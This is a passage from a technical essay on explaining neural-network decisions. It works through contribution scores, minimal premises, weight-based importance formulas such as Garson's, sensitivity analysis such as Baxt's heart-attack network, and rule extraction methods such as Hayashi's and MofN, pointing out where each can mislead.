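| Largest support | Number of new accounts | Payments now 30 days overdue, and number of credit inquiries |
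| Other significant support | Three measures of overdue payments | Not separated out |
| Time in credit file | The only significant factor against approval | The smallest contribution |

The two explanations differ because the first compares the applicant with the average applicant and the second compares her with the worst case. For a single unit and an input with a positive weight w, forgetting the value x lowers the sum by w(x - mean) in the first explanation and lowers the sum's low bound by w(x - minimum) in the second. Suppose this input is income, which ranges from $0 to $200,000 with a mean of $60,000, and an approved applicant earns $40,000. Her income counts against her in the first explanation because it is below the mean. But it is $40,000 above the minimum, so in the second explanation knowing it still helps to guarantee the approval.

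The rule that an explanation leaves out opposing evidence is a special case that applies to yes/no inputs. An opposing yes/no answer is already the worst possible value for the conclusion, so leaving it out changes nothing. A numerical input that opposes the conclusion can still appear in the explanation, because it is usually some way from its worst possible value.

This matters when a lender has to give reasons for a refusal. For a "false" conclusion, each input is compared with its best possible value. An applicant who earns $120,000, twice the average, is still $80,000 short of the maximum, so her income would appear among the contributions to the refusal. A letter saying she was refused because of her income would be wrong. Decision Explanation is a better basis for the letter because it would count her income in her favour.

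Both explanations can go badly wrong when two inputs can stand in for each other. Consider a small loan network with three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant owns a home (a), has savings (b) and has lived at the same address for a long time (c). A hidden unit computes h = tanh(3 + 3a + 3b), which is close to 1 if the applicant has a home or savings and close to -1 if she has neither. The output is h + 0.1c, and the network approves the loan if this is above 0. For an applicant with all three, the contributions are:

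| Input forgotten | Fall in output | Fall in low bound |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| Savings | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| Time at address | 0.1 | 0.2 |

After rescaling, the address gets 100 in both explanations. The home and the savings get about 0.01 in the first and 2.5 in the second. But the address can never change this network's decision, because h is always at least 0.995 away from zero and the address can move the output by only 0.1. The decision depends entirely on the home and the savings. Forgetting either one has almost no effect because the other is still there, and the program never forgets both at once when it calculates contributions.

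Levey criticized conventional sensitivity analysis partly because rerunning the whole network after each change takes a lot of computation. The shortcut that he also uses to rank missing inputs avoids these reruns, so forgetting pairs of inputs takes little computation as well. Eleven known inputs form 55 pairs, which a computer of the time could have handled easily.

### The search for minimal premises

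Conclusion Explanation also marks some inputs as "sufficient". Levey calls these the minimal premises, a set of known inputs that guarantees the conclusion without the others. To find them, the program removes the input with the smallest contribution and checks whether the conclusion still holds. It repeats this with the next smallest until the conclusion no longer holds, then restores the last input it removed and stops. The minimal premises are that input and all the inputs it never removed.

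For one unit with yes/no inputs, this procedure finds a minimal set of premises, as does MACIE's, which adds premises instead of removing them. With hidden units, it may not. In the small loan network, the program first treats the home as unknown, which leaves a low bound of 1.095. It then treats the savings as unknown too, which lowers the bound to -0.895, and the conclusion fails. The program restores the savings and reports two premises, savings and time at address. The savings alone would have been enough, because the low bound is 0.995 - 0.1 = 0.895 with the other two inputs unknown. The program missed this because it stopped before trying to remove the address.

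The remedy is to continue after a failure by restoring the input that was needed and trying the next one. One pass is enough, because an input that was needed when more facts were known is still needed when fewer are. Levey included such a check elsewhere in KnowledgeNet. When the program converts a whole network into rules, it discards any rule from which it could remove a condition without losing the conclusion. Software documented by CRIL, a computer science laboratory at Artois University in France, does something similar for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. It removes conditions and checks the rest until it can remove no more.

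For the real loan network, the premises were ten of the eleven known inputs, all except the time in the credit file. The search must therefore have failed on the second input it tried, and the other nine became premises without being tested individually. The approval may have depended on all ten, but testing every input might equally have cut the list to six or seven, few enough for a loan officer to use.

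The loose bounds can also make the list too long. In the earlier network, two hidden units copy the same input x, so the output is always 0.5. Once x is known, the program reaches the conclusion "true". If x is then treated as unknown, the low bound falls to -1.5 and the conclusion appears to fail. Conclusion Explanation would therefore report x as the one necessary premise, with a contribution of 100. Decision Explanation would correctly give x a contribution of 0, because x does not affect the output.

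In both cases, the reported premises may include unnecessary facts, but they guarantee the conclusion as long as the missing numbers fall within their assumed ranges.

### Sufficient reasons with exact checking

Researchers returned to this kind of explanation around 2018 and defined it exactly. An abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the decision, but would no longer do so if any value were removed. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) calls it the most common approach in formal explainable AI, the branch of explainable AI that requires explanations to be provably correct. Its example is a man of 1.82 m and 90 kg with blood type O+, whom an AI system classifies as at risk of a disease. If height and weight form an abductive explanation, the system would give the same answer for anyone of that height and weight, regardless of sex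 and blood type.

With the bias included, MACIE's rule for a single unit is the shortest explanation that meets this definition. Levey's premises always meet the first half of the definition within the assumed ranges, but sometimes fail the second half.

For a whole network, it is hard to check whether some inputs are sufficient, because a program must establish that no combination of the others reverses the decision. This is the verification problem described earlier, and no known method solves it quickly for every network. Removing inputs one at a time takes one such check per known input. Finding the shortest explanation is harder still, because a program may have to compare many sets of inputs, and thirteen inputs have 8,192 subsets.

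An exact explanation should be feasible for a network the size of Levey's, which needs at most thirteen checks, but may not be for a large one. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* acknowledges that formal methods may be unable to explain some complex models. Even a small image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 1,024 checks, which would take 17 minutes at one second each. Some checks also run out of time, as about 5% did for the 2026 contest winner on image classifiers. If each of thirteen checks independently had a 5% chance of running out of time, about half of all explanations would include at least one unfinished check.

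If the program runs out of time before it can test an input, it can keep that input in the explanation. The explanation may then be longer than necessary, as Levey's premises were, but it still guarantees the decision. A builder can choose how much computing time to use to shorten it.

Exact checking does not determine which explanation to show. In the small loan network, "has savings" and "owns a home" are both abductive explanations of the same approval. An applicant who sees only the first might think she would lose the loan if she spent her savings, even though owning a home is enough for approval. This is the same misunderstanding as in the dizziness example, and a mathematically exact explanation does not prevent it. Showing both explanations would prevent it, but some decisions have too many explanations to list.

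When the inputs are numbers, a program can choose the explanation that covers the most cases. A rule about people who weigh exactly 90 kg applies to few people, so a range is more useful. Suppose a unit approves a loan if income minus debts is more than $20,000, and the applicant has an income of $50,000 and debts of $10,000. The unit would also approve anyone with an income of at least $40,000 and debts of at most $15,000, or anyone with an income of at least $31,000 and debts of at most $10,000. Widening one range leaves less room for the other, so the program has to choose the most general combination.

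Many explanations differ only because the program has no information about how the inputs are related. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024) gives the example that a pregnant person is necessarily a woman. Suppose a unit has a bias of -1 and weights of 2 for "pregnant" and 2 for "woman". For a pregnant woman, MACIE's procedure would print both conditions, because "pregnant" alone gives K = 1 and U = 2. The second condition excludes only pregnant men, so a rule with "pregnant" alone would be just as safe in practice.

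The paper shows that ignoring relationships between inputs can produce exponentially more explanations, many of them redundant. If a decision depends on ten facts and each is recorded in two inputs, either of which is enough, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal explanations with the same meaning. The paper avoids this by taking the relationships into account when generating explanations. They have to be specified by hand or extracted from data, and a relationship that held only by chance in past records could cause an explanation to omit a condition that matters for the next patient.

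## Ranking inputs by the size of their weights

MACIE's rules and Levey's contributions explain one decision at a time. A bank may also want to know which inputs its loan network relies on in general, and the easiest way to find out is to look at the weights. MACIE treats a large weight as a sign of importance when it picks its next question. From 1991 onwards, researchers developed formulas that use the weights to score each input. Chemists and engineers still use these formulas, although the scores can be badly wrong.

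### When a weight can be read directly

Even in a network without hidden units, where a weight shows an input's effect directly, two weights are comparable only if an increase of 1 means about the same for both inputs. Suppose a loan unit has a weight of 0.00005 on income in dollars and -0.4 on the number of overdue payments, so that income looks negligible. If the bank records income in units of $10,000 instead, the income weight must be 0.5 to give the same output, and income ranks first.

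The usual remedy is to standardize each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical difference between applicants. For this reason, *engGNN* (2026) standardizes biological measurements before training a disease-classification network whose weights it uses to rank them.

Units don't distort a comparison of MACIE's weights, because every known input is +1 or -1. But when a condition is rare, one ranking can't show both its importance to a patient who has it and its effect across all patients. Suppose an allergy has a weight of 5 and affects one patient in a hundred, while fever has a weight of 2 and affects half of all patients. For a patient with the allergy, the allergy matters more than fever. Across all patients, fever causes about twice as much variation in the total, because the allergy input is nearly always the same.

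The inputs also have to be largely unrelated to one another. This condition is harder to meet, and standardizing does not help with it.

### Garson's shares and the signed alternative

With hidden units, an input reaches the output along several paths, and no single weight describes its effect. Garson proposed a way of combining the weights in the magazine *AI Expert* in 1991. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, describe the calculation:

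1. For each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output, multiply the two weights and ignore the sign.
2. Within each hidden unit, divide each input's product by the sum of all the inputs' products. This gives the input's share of that unit.
3. Average each input's shares over all the hidden units.

If w is the weight from an input to a hidden unit and v is the weight from that unit to the output, the formula is

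importance of input i = (sum over hidden units h of |w_ih × v_h| ÷ sum over inputs k of |w_kh × v_h|) ÷ number of hidden units

A network with two inputs, A and B, is enough to show what can go wrong:

| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from A | 2 | 2 |
| Weight from B | 1 | 0 |
| Weight to the output | 1 | -1 |
| A's share | 67% | 100% |
| B's share | 33% | 0% |

Garson's method gives A 83% of the importance and B 17%. But if the hidden units pass on their sums unchanged, the output is (2A + B) - 2A = B, so A has no effect. The method uses the absolute values of the weights, so it doesn't account for A's two paths cancelling.

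The alternative is to keep the signs and add up the products of the weights along each input's paths. Olden and Jackson used this "overall connection weight" in 2002. It gives A a score of 2 × 1 + 2 × (-1) = 0 and B a score of 1 × 1 + 0 × (-1) = 1, which is correct. When the hidden units are linear, as here, the signed sum equals the input's coefficient in the formula the network computes. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* accordingly pairs the signed sum with the coefficients of a standard linear method.

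With ordinary hidden units, however, the signed sum can be wrong in the opposite way. In the earlier two-gauge alarm, which sounds when exactly one gauge reports a fault, each gauge has a weight of 1 into one hidden unit and -1 into the other, and both hidden units have a weight of 1 to the output. The signed sum is 1 - 1 = 0 for both gauges, although nothing else affects the alarm. Each gauge's two paths do not cancel in the network, because the hidden units respond to different cases. Garson's method correctly gives each gauge 50%.

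"Garson's method" also refers to more than one formula. In step 2, all the products for a given hidden unit contain the same output weight, so it cancels out. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* prints the simplified formula, which contains only the input weights. A hidden unit that barely affects the output then counts as much as one that dominates it. The formula in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* instead multiplies each share by the size of the output weight.

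The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. Suppose the first hidden unit has weights of 1 from input A, 3 from input B and 10 to the output, while the second has weights of 1 from A, 0 from B and 0.1 to the output. If the units are linear, the output is 10.1A + 30B, so A's share should be about 25%. The simplified formula gives A 62.5%, and the other formula gives it 26%.

A 2025 chemistry paper, *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution*, gives another version of the formula, which keeps the sign of the output weight but not of the input weights. In the first two-input example, the scores for A and B would add up to zero, so calculating the percentages would require dividing by zero. This may be a misprint, but a reader who wants to reproduce the paper's percentages has to guess which formula was used.

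Sometimes the missing signs do little harm to the ranking. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, also from 2025, uses Garson's method on a network that estimates the concentrations of two similar compounds from two electrical currents. In the first three hidden units listed for one of the compounds, that compound's own current always raises the estimate and the other current lowers it, so neither current's effects cancel across those units. Garson's percentages still don't show that the network subtracts one current from the other, which is probably what a chemist would most like to know.

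### Related inputs mislead even without hidden units

Suppose a loan unit has a weight of 4 on income and 3 on savings, both standardized. The bank then adds a second field with the same income. Weights of 2 and 2 on the two income fields give the same decisions as before, and so do 4 and 0, or 10 and -6. The even split moves savings to the top of the ranking, while with 10 and -6, one of the income fields seems to count heavily against the applicant.

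Real inputs are rarely exact copies of each other, but some, such as annual income and monthly salary, come close. The training examples then contain little information about how to divide the weight between them. Statisticians have tried to divide the importance by converting the inputs into uncorrelated ones, measuring the importance of those, and then reallocating it to the original inputs. *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (2025) finds that a poorly chosen conversion can produce completely wrong importances even in linear regression.

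*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) changes the training by giving some examples more influence than others, so that the inputs become less correlated. This improved the importance scores of image networks in every simulated scenario, but its effect on prediction was mixed.

A large weight can also belong to an input that contains no information about the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. The first records the brain signal plus a disturbance from the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so the weights are 1 and -1. Ranking by size would therefore rate the heartbeat channel as equal in importance to the channel that contains the brain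 signal.

In their next example, the first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and -1.5 in the other, while the uninformative second channel averages 0 in both. Because the noise in the two channels is related, the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. With the means and variances in the example, and both conditions equally common, adding the second channel would reduce the share of misclassified cases from about 7% to about 1%.

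The same thing could happen in a medical expert system. If a forehead thermometer reads too high in a hot room, a network that also receives the room temperature will learn to subtract part of that temperature from the reading. A doctor who saw only the ranked weights might conclude that a cold room is a symptom. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that in photographs, a network can make a similar correction using parts of the background that reflect the lighting.

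For linear models, Haufe and colleagues replace the weights with an activation pattern. With a single output, each input's score is its covariance with the model's total, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. In the heartbeat example, the total is the brain signal alone, which is unrelated to the heartbeat, so the second channel scores 0. In the other example, the pattern is proportional to 1 and 0 instead of 1 and 2.

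Whether this is an improvement depends on what the user wants to know. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who needs to know which brain areas produce the signal in order to decide where to cut. Relying on the weights could then be disastrous. But an engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor fails needs the weights, because they show that the network would stop removing the heartbeat. An explanation facility has to account for the network's answer, so it shouldn't hide the second channel, but it could list it as a correction instead of as evidence.

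The size of the problem also depends on how accurate the second sensor is. If its random error varies as much as the heartbeat does, the best weight on it shrinks from -1 to -0.5, because subtracting a poor measurement adds noise as well as removing it.

### Simulations with known answers

Nobody can tell from real data which ranking method is best, because the true ranking is unknown. An earlier comparison of eight methods popular in ecology had this weakness. Olden, Joy and Death (*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, 2004) instead simulated data from numerical relationships they had defined, and compared each method's ranking with the true one.

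The signed products had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Only the signed products consistently put all the inputs in the right order, while the other methods identified only the first few important inputs or none. Garson's method did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other.

Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that most earlier comparisons had the same methodological flaws, and he ran a new simulation designed to avoid them. Garson's method did better than the signed products on every sample he simulated.

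Both results can be correct, because the better method depends on the network. Suppose the output is 0.1 × tanh(10A) + 10 × tanh(0.1B), where inputs A and B are each +1 or -1 and each has its own hidden unit. The signed products are 1 for both inputs, so they look equally important. But A can only move the output by 0.1 either way, because its hidden unit is saturated, meaning it is already so close to its limit that a stronger input hardly changes it. B moves the output by about 1.0. The version of Garson's method that keeps the output weights gives A 1% and B 99%, much closer to the true 9% and 91%. When paths cancel, as in the first two-input example, the signed products are better. One set of simulations therefore cannot show which method to trust for a different kind of network.

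Kingston and colleagues give an example in which the signed products fail badly. They generated a series of numbers in which each value depends on those 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, plus random noise, and trained networks to predict the next value. One network received only the three relevant inputs, and another received the last 15 values.

| Input | True weight | Network with 3 inputs, no hidden units | Network with 15 inputs, 2 hidden units |
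|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step back | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 steps back | -0.6 | -0.680 | -1.344 |
| 9 steps back | -0.5 | -0.555 | -0.987 |
| 12 steps back | 0 | not included | 3.498 |
| 13 steps back | 0 | not included | 3.530 |
| Prediction error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

The larger network's two highest scores belong to inputs that have no direct effect on the next value. Yet its error was slightly lower than the smaller network's, and the two networks' predictions looked almost the same when plotted. If those scores described real effects, the irrelevant inputs would have made the predictions very inaccurate. The hidden units must have suppressed most of these inputs' effect, probably because one unit was saturated.

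Kingston and colleagues guarded against such scores with a variation of a test by Olden and Jackson. They shuffled the target values, which destroys any real relationship with the inputs, then retrained the network and recalculated the scores. After many repetitions, they kept an input only if its original score was higher than 95% of its scores on shuffled data. They removed the inputs and hidden units that failed, retrained the network and started again.

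This took four rounds with one training method and seven with another, but both ended with the three correct inputs and no hidden units. The test is useful because it estimates how large a score would be by chance, which the formulas do not account for. It also requires a lot of retraining, which was practical for a network with 15 inputs but would take a great deal of computation for a large modern one.

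### Changing an input and watching the output

Sensitivity analysis does not examine the weights. Klimasauskas explained it to programmers in *NEURAL NETS TELL WHY*, published in the same year as Garson's article. The program raises one input slightly and records the output, then lowers the input slightly and records the output again. It divides the difference between the two outputs by the total change in the input, and repeats this for every other input.

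His example is a loan applicant for whom the network's output is 0.3, when approval requires 0.5:

| Change | New output | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 10% | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Income down 10% | 0.15 | -0.15 |
| Expenses up 10% | 0.25 | -0.05 |
| Expenses down 10% | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Owns a home instead of renting | 0.31 | +0.01 |

Klimasauskas concludes that low income is the main reason for the refusal. The table is more useful to the applicant than any ranking of weights, because it shows that 10% more income would be enough for approval. The table applies only to this applicant, and Klimasauskas warns that owning a home might be the most important factor for somebody else.

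Sensitivity analysis can miss an important input because it tests only small changes. If a unit computes tanh(5x) and x is 1, the output is 0.9999 and its slope is only 0.0009. The analysis would rank x near the bottom, although changing x to -1 would reverse the output. In a network that Klimasauskas trained on artificial data, the output was sensitive to an input only near a boundary where the decision changed, so the method is least informative about the clearest cases. One input mattered most when it was between 0.45 and 0.55 and a second input was above 0.7.

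His remedy is to make the change larger until the output responds, and to treat the size needed as a rough measure of confidence. Levey's contributions also use a larger change. Both remedies fail when two inputs can substitute for each other, as the home and the savings did in the small loan network.

A general ranking also requires a way to combine results from different cases, and Corbett-Clark's *Explanation from Neural Networks* (1998) reviews several. Saito and Nakano's 1988 diagnostic system either switched on one symptom with all the others off, or averaged the effect of changing that symptom over all the cases. The results agreed with the figures doctors used.

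However, averaging can hide an input's influence. In the two-gauge alarm, a fault report from one gauge sets off the alarm in some cases and silences it in others, so its average effect can be zero. Goh and Wong avoided this by adding up the absolute sizes of the changes, but the totals don't show the direction of those changes.

### Baxt's heart-attack network

William Baxt found a real example of an input with different effects in different patients. He had trained a network to recognize heart attacks from information available in an emergency department. In Baxt (1990), *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making*, the network learned from half the patients, then correctly identified 92% of the heart attacks and 96% of the other cases in the remaining half. It still found 80% of the heart attacks after he removed the patients whose electrocardiograms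 showed one.

Baxt reported that, in a later test on 331 patients, the network detected 97.2% of heart attacks and correctly ruled out a heart attack in 96.2% of the other patients. The corresponding figures for the physicians treating the same patients were 77.7% and 84.7%. Baxt cautioned that the network needed a trial on a larger group.

To find out what the network was using, Baxt changed one input at a time in each patient's record and plotted the effects on the output. For some inputs, the effects fell into two clusters. For example, an input might raise the output by 0.6 in half the patients and leave it unchanged in the rest. Its average effect would be 0.3, but no patient's output would change by that amount.

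Baxt (1994), in *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction*, traced the clusters to the patients' other findings. The same finding had different effects in different clinical contexts. A ranking with one number per input, whether from weights or sensitivities, cannot represent this.

Some of these associations contradicted accepted medical teaching. Baxt argued that they must contribute to the network's performance because it was so accurate, but an accurate network can also contain associations that do not help it. Some may have arisen by chance in a sample of a few hundred patients, and some inputs may have served only to correct others. A better test would have been to retrain the network without a suspicious input and compare its accuracy on new patients with that of the original.

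Corbett-Clark concluded that sensitivity analysis provides insight into a network's solution but does not explain why a particular case was put in a particular class. This criticism is fair to the averaged versions, but it seems too harsh on Klimasauskas's loan table, which identifies a change that would reverse the decision.

### Newer scores with the same problems

Many current importance scores work on networks of any size. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, fit a linear formula to the network's behaviour around one case and use its coefficients as scores. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) show in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that this brings back the noise-cancelling problem.

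In their example, the answer depends on whether two signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. The network receives x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ - d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. The ideal network computes (x₁ - x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes the noise and leaves s₁ × s₂. When s₁ is 1 and s₂ is -1, the slopes of this formula are -1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 2 for x₃, so x₃ looks twice as important as either of the other inputs even though it contains only noise.

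The PatternLocal method applies Haufe's conversion to the local formula, using training examples similar to the case being explained. In this example, it reduces the score of x₃ almost to zero. It also assigned less importance to irrelevant pixels than other methods did on artificial images for which the relevant pixels were known. It needs the training data and enough examples close to the case.

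Measuring each input's relationship with the outcome separately would also give x₃ a score of zero, but it would give zero to both gauges in the alarm example too, as information gain did. *cc-Shapley* (2026) rejects one-at-a-time measures as insufficient and argues that importance scores need causal information, which neither the weights nor the training examples supply.

An experiment with photographs of cats and dogs raises a more basic doubt. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on each of three sets of images. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark, which a network could use as a clue. In the second, half the dogs and half the cats had the watermark, so it was no help in telling them apart. The third had no watermarks. The researchers then applied five popular scoring methods to test images with and without the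 watermark.

All five methods gave the watermark high importance, whichever images the network had been trained on, even if none of them contained a watermark. Whether a test image contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the scores, while the watermark's usefulness as a clue during training explained at most 3%. The score maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no trained network. The watermark's scores also fell substantially when the researchers reversed the brightness coding so that bright areas had small values, much as changing the units of income alters its weight.

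This casts doubt on a well-known success of such methods. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used one to show that a network recognized horses partly by a photographer's watermark. The network may well have done so, but the method would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the network had ignored it.

A simpler test did detect the problem in the networks of Clark and colleagues. They measured how often a network gave a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Networks trained with the misleading watermarks scored 92% on similar images but 79% on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with this balanced distribution of watermarks scored 89% on both.

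## Turning the whole network into a set of rules

An if-then rule can combine several conditions, so it can express that a symptom matters only alongside another, which a ranking of inputs cannot. MACIE's rules explain only single conclusions, though, and users see them after the system has started giving advice. Builders also wanted rules for the whole network, which a specialist could read before anyone relied on the system. A doctor reading them might spot a dangerous rule that no test case had revealed.

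Hayashi also expected the rules to save much of the labour of building an expert system by hand. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, point out that rules can transfer what a network has learned to programs that are not neural networks.

### Levey's search through the combinations

KnowledgeNet takes the inputs in order and tries each yes/no input as true, false and unknown. After each choice, it applies the conclusion test. If the decision can no longer change, the values set so far become a candidate rule. It then goes back to try the next combination. It discards any candidate that would still hold with one of its conditions removed.

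The earlier unit with inputs for fever, a rash and a high white cell count has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. One of them is a fever, a rash and a high count. The program discards it, because a fever and a high count are enough. Three rules survive:

- If the patient has a fever and a high count, the patient has the disease.
- If the patient has a rash and a high count, the patient has the disease.
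- If the count is not high, the patient does not have the disease.

The rules describe the unit completely. The only case they don't cover is a patient with a high count and neither of the other signs, and the unit gives no answer for that patient either.

If each input can be yes, no or unknown, ten inputs have 59,049 combinations and twenty have about 3.5 billion. For a numeric input, Levey uses low, medium, high and "unknown", so the loan network's thirteen inputs have 4¹³, or about 67 million. Once a combination guarantees a conclusion, the program skips the combinations that only add conditions to it. The user can also limit the number of conditions in a rule. A limit of four would leave about 66,000 combinations, but it would miss the one loan rule that Levey prints, which has six conditions and guarantees approval whatever the other seven inputs are.

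That guarantee holds only for the exact values the search tested. If incomes range from $0 to $200,000 with a mean of $60,000, "low" means exactly $50,000, "medium" $60,000 and "high" $150,000. Most people would take "income is high" to include an applicant who earns $180,000, but the search never tested that figure, and a network with hidden units may treat it differently from $150,000. Levey acknowledges that the conversion loses some precision. He offers the rules as an aid to studying the network, and KnowledgeNet does not use them to make decisions.

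### Hayashi's shortcut

Hayashi's method avoids most of these combinations. His program records each biochemical test at one of three levels of abnormality, using three input cells that switch on one after another like the marks on a thermometer. The search for rules works like this:

1. Choose a disease, set one input to one of its possible values and leave the others unknown.
2. Apply the conclusion test to the hidden cells and then to the disease's output cell.
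3. If the output is undecided, find the largest weight into it from a cell that is still unknown. If that cell belongs to an input, choose that input. If it is a hidden cell, choose the unknown input with the largest weight into it.
4. Give the chosen input the value that pushes the cell's total further in the direction it already leans, and return to step 2.
5. When the output settles, record the known inputs as the conditions of a rule. Then start again with another value or another input.

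The paper's steps go straight from adding an input to recording the rule, without returning to the conclusion test. If the steps are taken literally, no rule can have more than two conditions. But the paper also covers the case where the program has used every input and the output is still undecided, so Hayashi almost certainly meant the program to repeat the test.

The inputs are sex and nine tests, so each disease has 2 + 9 × 3 = 29 starting points, each producing at most one rule. Levey's search space would contain 786,432 combinations per disease.

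Hayashi's search saves work, but it can produce rules with unnecessary conditions. On the unit with fever, rash and white cell count, it has six starting points and produces five different rules. Three are the ones listed above. The other two are "no fever and no high count" and "no rash and no high count", both of which rule out the disease, although "no high count" alone is enough to do that. Hayashi removes exact duplicates but has no step for removing unnecessary conditions. His search can also miss rules because it follows only one path from each starting point.

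The program then adds two kinds of label. One, such as "Very Very True" or "Possibly True", describes the truth of the whole rule and depends on the relative size of the output cell's total. The other, such as "Very Important" or "Moderately Important", describes how strongly each condition affects the conclusion. An invented example is "if GGT is very abnormal (Very Important) and the patient is male (Moderately Important), then alcoholic liver damage (Possibly True)".

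A doctor could easily misread "Possibly True". Every rule has passed the conclusion test, so the network will always give the rule's conclusion when the conditions hold. The label is closer to Levey's Decisiveness, and like Decisiveness it does not measure how often the answer is right.

### Did twelve rules beat the network?

Hayashi's 536 patients came from a university-affiliated hospital, whose physicians had already diagnosed them. He compared the network with linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method that classifies cases by weighted sums of the inputs.

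| | Training patients correct | Test patients correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hayashi's network | 100% | 75.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 68.4% | 65.0% |

Of the 163 test patients, the network diagnosed 123 correctly and the statistical method 106. A lead of 17 patients is probably not just luck, though it comes from a single random split. The network's accuracy fell from 100% on the training patients to 75.5% on the test patients, which suggests that it had partly memorized the training patients. Rules that describe the network faithfully would include whatever it had memorized.

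The paper gives two sizes for the training set. It assigns 373 patients to training, which with the 163 makes 536, but then reports the results "by using training data from 345 patients". If 345 is right, 28 patients are unaccounted for.

The program extracted 48 rules, of which 12 confirm a disease and 36 exclude one. Hayashi evaluated twelve of the 48, four confirming and eight excluding, and reports a "total diagnostic accuracy" of 87.7%. These twelve rules appear to be 12 percentage points more accurate than the network they came from.

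The paper does not specify which patients this figure refers to. If they were the 163 test patients, the rules were right for 143, 20 more than the network. But a rule that has passed the conclusion test gives the network's answer wherever it applies, so the rules could score higher only if they applied to an easier group of patients or if Hayashi's separate method of reasoning with the labels changed some answers. If they were the 373 training patients, the rules were right for 327 and the network for all 373, so the conversion reduced accuracy. The percentage does not fit 345 patients, since 302 correct would be 87.5% and 303 would be 87.8%.

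It is also unclear what Hayashi counted as correct. If he scored each disease separately as present or absent, a program that excluded all four diseases in every patient would score 75%, because each patient has only one. If he picked the twelve rules because they did well on the same patients, the score overstates their accuracy. So the rules' 87.7% is not comparable with the network's 75.5%, and it is not evidence that the rules improved on the network. The paper does not report how often the rules and the network agreed, which would have been more informative.

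Hayashi returned to the same diseases with newer extraction methods in *Diagnosis of hepatobiliary disorders using rules extracted from artificial neural networks* (Hayashi, Setiono and Yoshida, 1999).

### More than 400 rules for one diagnosis

For an earlier medical system, described in *Medical diagnostic expert system based on PDP model*, Saito and Nakano (1988) trained a network on 300 patients and extracted rules with at most four conditions each. Towell and Shavlik report that this still produced more than 400 rules for just one of the network's 23 outputs.

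At that rate, converting the whole network would take over 9,000 rules, while the solar flare system THEO had about 700. Doctors are not going to check 9,000 rules before a system goes into use.

Baron describes another of their methods, RN, which handles numerical inputs. It starts from a training example that the network accepts and varies one input at a time to find the range in which the network still accepts the example. The rule combines all these ranges, and the program then excludes any training examples that the rule wrongly includes.

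Varying inputs separately can produce a rule that disagrees with the network. The earlier unit approves a loan if income minus debts is more than $20,000. For an applicant with an income of $50,000 and debts of $10,000, any income above $30,000 is enough if her debts stay fixed, and any debts below $30,000 are acceptable if her income stays fixed. A rule combining these two limits would approve somebody with an income of $31,000 and debts of $29,000, whom the network would refuse. The program corrects this only if the training data happen to include such a person.

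### Accurate, faithful or readable

Towell and Shavlik assessed the accuracy, fidelity and readability of extracted rules. Accuracy is the share of new cases that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer. To assess readability, they counted rules and conditions and checked whether individual rules made sense.

They worked on recognizing promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene, and on finding splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that a cell removes before it makes a protein. They converted rules from the biological literature into a network, trained the network to correct them and then extracted rules from it. Most of the hidden units therefore started out with a name, which the extracted rules could use instead of conditions like MACIE's "cell 12 is true". The names still fit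 only if training leaves the meaning of the units more or less intact.

They compared two ways of extracting the rules. The first, SUBSET, looks for sets of inputs whose weights are enough to switch a unit on, much like Saito and Nakano's method. The second, MofN, looks for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true".

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate MofN with a unit that has seven inputs, each either 0 or 1, and switches on when the weights of the inputs that are 1 total more than 10.9. The weights for inputs A, C and F are close to 6.1, and the other four are close to 1.1. The program groups similar weights and replaces each with its group's average. One large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5, while two large ones add up to 12.2, so the small weights never matter and the rule is "at least 2 of A, C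 and F". When the weights are less clear-cut, the program also drops groups that no training example needs, then retrains the biases to correct the errors this introduces.

This unit would take three ordinary rules: A and C, A and F, C and F. A unit that requires "at least 5 of 10" would take 252 rules. That explains much of the difference in length on the promoter problem, where SUBSET produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions and a typical MofN set had nine rules.

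MofN's rules were about as accurate as the network on new cases, and SUBSET's were significantly worse. The results for fidelity, which Towell and Shavlik measured on the training examples, are less reassuring:

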